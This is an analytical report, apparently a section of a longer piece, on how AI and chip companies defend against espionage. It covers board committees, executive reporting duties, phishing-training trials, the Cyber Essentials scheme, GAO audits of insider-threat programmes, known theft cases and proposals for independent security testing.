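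Nvidia's board has since set up a committee of three independent directors for national security and export controls. The committee, created on 17 November, will meet at least every quarter, sometimes without management. Nvidia said that its national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. Suzanne Nora Johnson, the committee's chair, spent two decades at the bank Goldman Sachs and became a director only in July, according to Nvidia (2026). The committee will therefore depend heavily on the outside experts it plans to hire. The direct reporting line is probably the most useful change, because staff who worry about a customer can raise it with the committee if the chief executive favours that customer.

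### Briefings and reporting duties

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, advises teaching executives to recognise manipulation. An approach may begin with a business introduction, drinks at a conference or a dating app. It rarely begins with a request for secrets. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep things quiet. Ma reported O'Neill's warning that by the time security staff object, the executive may be "emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". Organisations should therefore brief executives before anyone is under suspicion, and colleagues need a way to report concerns without the executive's permission.

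A briefing can tell an executive about the FBI's public warnings on Chinese spying and Chinese intelligence's interest in the company's technology. It may not change the executive's behavior. Most people who have affairs already know they are taking a risk, and O'Neill's warning signs also describe many honest business friendships.

A duty to report relationships would probably have changed more. American security-clearance holders must report close and continuing contact with foreign nationals. The House committee said Huang could not recall whether he had an active clearance or had disclosed his affairs to the government. A company can write a narrower duty into its executives' contracts, covering close personal relationships with anyone who works for a customer, supplier, investor or competitor, or for a foreign government. The duty should apply regardless of the other person's nationality.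 If Huang had reported the relationship to an independent director when it began, the board could then have kept him away from Megaspeed's orders.

An executive's duty to report romantic relationships should cover only those with people who have a business or official interest in the company. That limit answers much of the objection that directors should stay out of executives' love lives. Some executives who are deceiving a spouse will also deceive the board, but concealment would then be a breach of contract that the board could act on without proving espionage. An honest report would leave a blackmailer with much less to threaten. The report should go to a director or an outside lawyer, because the company's general counsel usually works for the chief executive.

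Rules about devices depend less on candour. For trips to high-risk countries, a company can give executives a clean phone and laptop that hold only what they need there, and wipe both afterwards. If the House committee's account is accurate, this would have greatly reduced what anyone could copy from Huang's devices in China. Chief executives tend to exempt themselves from inconvenient rules, so the security team should report exceptions to the board.

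### Do better boards have fewer breaches?

Research on board engagement is thin and hard to interpret. Julia Higgs and colleagues studied breaches that American companies reported from 2005 to 2014 and found that companies with a board-level technology committee were more likely to report one. The link came mostly from young committees and weakened as they became established. After breaches by outsiders, share prices fell less at companies with such a committee.

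Boards may set up technology committees because their companies are already targets; the committees themselves presumably don't attract hackers. Companies that look harder for intrusions also find more of them. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions, and one detects and reports six while the other detects and reports two, the data will show three times as many intrusions at the company with better detection.

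Juhee Kwon, Jackie Rees Ulmer and Tawei Wang (2013) had earlier studied executives rather than directors. Companies with an IT executive in their top management team were less likely to report a breach. The executive may have improved security, or it may only be that well-run companies both promote their IT chiefs and patch their servers.

Which committee a board's cyber expert sits on may matter more than the expertise itself. In 2024 Diligent, which sells software to boards, and Bitsight, which rates companies' security, compared more than 4,000 companies. Those with a cyber expert on the audit committee or a specialised risk committee had an average security rating of about 700, compared with about 580 for those whose expert sat on neither. Very few companies had a cyber expert on the board, so the comparison depends on a small group. Both sponsors also make money when boards take an interest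 in security. The result is still plausible, because an expert outside those committees may hear about security only once or twice a year.

These studies also provide little evidence about espionage. Most public breach records in the United States exist because state laws make companies notify people whose personal data has leaked. No comparable law makes a company announce that someone has copied its research, so a company that had lost its most valuable secrets could appear in the data as having no breaches.

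## How well the measures work

Like the research on boards, the evidence on most other defences reveals little about espionage. Companies know what security they have bought and how many people they have trained, but rarely how much know-how this has saved. A security measure can be effective in four ways:

- It can reduce the number of successful thefts, as a two-person rule for copying weights should.
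- It can make theft more expensive, so that an intelligence service tries less often or has to use its best people.
- It can help the company notice a theft sooner, while it can still cut off the thief's access.
- It can make what the thief takes less useful, for example because the file is encrypted or lacks the fabrication settings.

A company's expected yearly loss is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the average damage from a success. If a company faces two serious attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and each success costs it $200 million, its expected yearly loss is $40 million. Catching thieves before they copy half of the valuable files could save about as much as halving their chance of getting in. Companies tend to judge their security by the number of thefts, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

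### Why better security can look worse

Many thefts go undetected or unreported, so the number of publicly known cases depends on how hard companies look and how much they disclose, as well as on how often spies succeed.

Suppose a company suffers ten thefts over several years and detects two. After improving its access controls and monitoring, it suffers five thefts over the next few years and detects four. A director who saw only the records would conclude that the new security had failed, because recorded thefts doubled even though actual thefts halved.

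The average time to detection can mislead in the same way. Say the company noticed each of the first two thefts after a month. With better monitoring, it notices three more after a month each and also finds an intruder who has been inside for three years. The average for these four later cases is almost ten months, up from one, because the company found someone it would previously have missed.

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects defence contractors, gave the Pentagon three hiring options and projected how many extra violations and vulnerabilities each would uncover, according to *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, a summary of a 2026 audit. The largest option would have added 436 staff. More than two years later, the Pentagon had adopted none of them. Adopting one would probably have put more problems on contractors' records while improving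 their security.

Medical researchers get around such problems by giving a treatment to patients chosen at random. Security researchers can't choose at random which AI companies spies target, and the companies with the best security are often the ones spies most want to steal from. But researchers can assign a defence at random and test it with a simulated attack.

### The phishing trial

Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password, and they are easy to imitate safely. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent its staff one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed the results for 19,789 employees. The hospital had randomly divided them into five groups. In four groups, people who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds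 of training page, while in the fifth they saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The wording of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

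One reason is that few people absorbed the training. Only those who clicked on an email saw it, more than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed it. People who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which covered about 14,000 employees over 15 months, found no benefit from this kind of training and some evidence of harm. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found that training helped slightly, but a plain warning email worked just as well. The researchers also interviewed 25 employees and found that training could make people overconfident.

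*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the most favourable recent result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of continuous training. The researchers acknowledge that their design did not fully rule out other explanations. The hospital trial deserves more weight because it is very large and compared trained and untrained people who received the same emails.

The title of UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* slightly overstates the result, but it is close enough to true for a company targeted by a state. Suppose a foreign intelligence service sends phishing emails to 50 engineers and needs only one to click. If each engineer independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 99.5%. If training reduces each engineer's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click is still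 98.7%.

A state would also write more convincing emails than the hospital did, perhaps about the engineer's own research, but AI engineers may be better than hospital staff at noticing a fake web address. The trial is only weak evidence about briefings on fake recruiters or blackmail, because an employee has weeks to think about a strange job offer but only seconds to think about a link. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of those briefings.

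Companies can do more by making a mistaken click less harmful. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that it knew of no successful phishing of its 85,000 employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. These devices won't log in to a fake site, however convincing the email was. This is Google's own account, it covers only what Google noticed, and a key doesn't stop malware, but the result is still more encouraging than anything in the training studies.

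### Cyber Essentials and Secure Innovation

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic technical controls, and 516 that had never had one. It did not count attacks, because successful ones are rare for many organisations and victims may not admit to them.

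The evidence on the certificate is mostly opinion. Of its users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never held it were similarly confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor guide to how well the controls work. Users were more worried about a successful attack than those organisations were (5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7). This is probably a healthier attitude, but it doesn't show that they suffered fewer break-ins.

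The comparison has other weaknesses. The companies that issue the certificates passed the survey on to their own customers, and the researchers could not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. Asked whether the scheme had reduced incidents involving suppliers, 8% of users said they had noticed a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

Two older technical studies, which Pye Tait Consulting summarises, are more persuasive because the researchers examined software flaws. In 2015 Jose Such and colleagues analysed 200 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet, and judged that the five controls would deal with 99% of them. In 2019 they found 137 relevant flaws at 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these and partly dealt with another 29%. The 2019 study is probably the better guide for a start-up, since its results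 come from real firms.

The insurance evidence is less precise than the ministers' figure of 92% suggests, because an earlier comparison using 2022 data put the reduction in claims at 80%.

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held the certificate in early 2024. Most of the five million are tiny businesses, though, and about 31% of large businesses were certified.

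These results apply only partly to espionage because, as Pye Tait Consulting notes, the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks. The controls mainly force a state to use something better than free hacking tools, but that is still worth the small cost of a certificate.

There is even less evidence about Secure Innovation, the Five Eyes advice for technology start-ups. According to the UK NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024), more than 500 British companies had used it to create an action plan. NPSA and the UK NCSC also announced part-funded security reviews for up to 500 early-stage companies. Both numbers measure uptake, and neither body seems to have published a study of whether the companies became harder to steal from.

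The reviews would be fairly easy to study. If more companies apply than the scheme can fund, officials could choose by lottery. A year later, with the companies' permission, outside testers could try to break into both those that received reviews and those that didn't.

### Official audits of insider-threat programmes

Audits of American government programmes bear more directly on espionage, because those programmes exist partly to catch spies. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The department had created its insider-threat programme in 2014 but still had not implemented seven required measures. GAO recommended that it track its responses to independent reviewers' findings, bring scattered responsibilities together and work out the staff and money the programme needed, according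 to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Help DOE Advance Insider Threat Program Implementation*.

Another GAO audit covered the inspection of defence contractors. In fiscal year 2025, inspectors carried out more than 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. That is about 18 violations per 100 reviews. Nearly 60% of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information reaches a system or person not cleared for it. Most data spills are probably careless mistakes, so the total is a poor measure of spying.

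The government's security clearance data also contain significant errors that make the vetting system hard to oversee, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). In July 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had implemented only one of 14 priority recommendations from the previous year. GAO said personnel vetting was one of two areas that still needed attention.

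An auditor can check whether an agency has trained its analysts, but not how many spies those analysts missed, so an agency could meet every standard and still employ a spy. These audits are therefore weak evidence about whether insider-threat programmes catch anyone, but much better evidence that organisations leave such programmes unfinished, even when they have a legal duty and nuclear secrets to protect. AI companies have neither the same legal duty nor a public auditor, so an outsider should be cautious about assuming that a company's staff follow its written programme.

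### What the known cases can show

| Case | Who noticed, and how | How long it took | What had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Linwei Ding), 2022–23 | Google, after learning of his appearance at a Beijing conference | 19 months from the first upload | 1,255 documents |
| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Details of how OpenAI develops its technology |
| TSMC, 2025 | TSMC, through routine monitoring | Not public | Photographs of files about its newest process |
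| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 | Staff, who found a recorder behind a television | About two days for that device | Dozens of recordings, according to prosecutors |
| Nvidia, 2026 | US intelligence agencies, which had reports on Alice Huang's contacts | Months passed before some directors apparently knew | Nothing that public evidence establishes |

TSMC is the only company here whose routine monitoring is known to have given the first warning. Google already had the logs it needed, which suggests some companies would gain more from having people review their existing records than from collecting new ones.

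Five cases can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how common it is. The sample is also biased, because a case becomes known only when someone notices it. The recorded delays leave out every spy who is still undetected, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest. The table can't be used to rank the companies either, because OpenAI's two appearances could mean that it has worse security, attracts more spies or catches more of them.

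The lack of any confirmed public theft of model weights is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose five frontier companies have each been worth robbing for four years, which makes 20 company-years. If thefts happen at random and three are expected over that period, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. The lack of confirmed thefts therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of one per company about every seven years. If only a quarter of thefts become public, it can't rule out one every 20 months. A rate that high is unlikely for other reasons, including that Chinese models still trail American ones by months.

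### Can anyone check the companies' claims?

When RAND rated Anthropic's security from the outside, Anthropic objected that the reviewers had not seen its internal systems. A government with the right access and staff could settle that kind of dispute. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* that American specialists doubt their government could do so for AI.

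*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between April and July. Most of them had worked in government. When asked about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, some said that the government lacks its own technical experts and depends on the industry it is supposed to check. Others said that decision-makers cannot "independently verify the behaviors of AI systems" before using them, because the government has no way of its own to test them.

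The survey covers one government, and the answers are mainly about how AI models behave rather than how well companies protect them from theft, so it does not establish that governments in general cannot verify AI companies' security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and don't give the share who held this view. The conclusion probably applies to security as well, because a government short of AI experts will struggle to judge whether a limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights. But the NSA and FBI have plenty of people who know how to break into networks, so access to the companies may be a bigger obstacle than expertise.

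A government inspector also has to be free to report bad news. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants American companies to move quickly might not welcome a finding that one of them has poor security.

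Private auditors have a different conflict of interest, since an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they choose. It proposes a body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. The same arrangement would suit security audits. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for security audits, because locks, logs and access lists change more slowly than models.

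California could be an early test of such checks, because its 2025 law holds frontier developers to their own published security measures. As passed, the law did not require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If the state relies on the companies' own descriptions, a regulator probably won't learn that a control has failed until after a theft.

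### Getting better evidence

Simulated attacks by outsiders would help most. A company could put a harmless file the size of a model's weights in the same kind of storage as the real ones. Testers with the resources of RAND's SL3 attacker (ten experienced people, several months and $1 million) would then try to steal it. The company would learn whether they succeeded, how much time and money they used, and how long its staff took to notice. Britain's financial sector has run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014, with attacks modelled on intelligence about real hackers.

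A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only limited evidence that the system is secure. Even after ten independent attacks fail, the next could have about a one in four chance of success. Testers can't blackmail engineers or spend a billion dollars, so no test can fully imitate an SL5 operation. A company can also make its results look better by putting its weakest systems off limits, so an independent body should choose the targets and see the full results.

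Confidential incident reporting would address companies' silence about thefts. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes to a NASA-run system that removes their names before sharing the lessons. AI and quantum companies could report thefts and near misses to a similar body, which would publish totals and common methods without naming the victims, so investors would have no single company to punish.

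Such reports could also help estimate how many thefts nobody reports. Suppose companies report 20 thefts in a year, the FBI independently learns of 15, and six are on both lists. The companies reported six of the FBI's 15, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all thefts, the total would be about 50, although the two lists contain only 29 separate thefts. In practice, some thefts are easier for everyone to spot, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The FBI would also have to exclude cases it learned about from the companies.

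Staged tests of staff could fill the gap in the training research. A company could brief a random half of its teams about fake recruiters. A few months later, it could send everyone a suspicious offer of paid consulting and compare how many people in each half reported it. It could also have a trusted employee try to copy a marked file and see whether anyone intervened. If staff caught 16 of 20 such attempts, the company would have some reason to think it detects about 80% of similar real ones, and could allow for the missed thefts when reading its records. The true share is probably lower, because a patient spy would be harder to catch than a colleague posing as one.

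Small companies can't run such trials alone. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in click rates. A quantum start-up with 30 employees would have to pool its results with dozens of others. A government scheme like the Secure Innovation reviews could organise this.

Staff may also resent being tricked, and a fake recruiter is more intrusive than a fake email. UC San Diego Health told its employees that it ran phishing tests, without saying when, and promised that the results would not affect their jobs. An AI company should do the same, because an employee punished for failing a test will be less likely to report a real approach.
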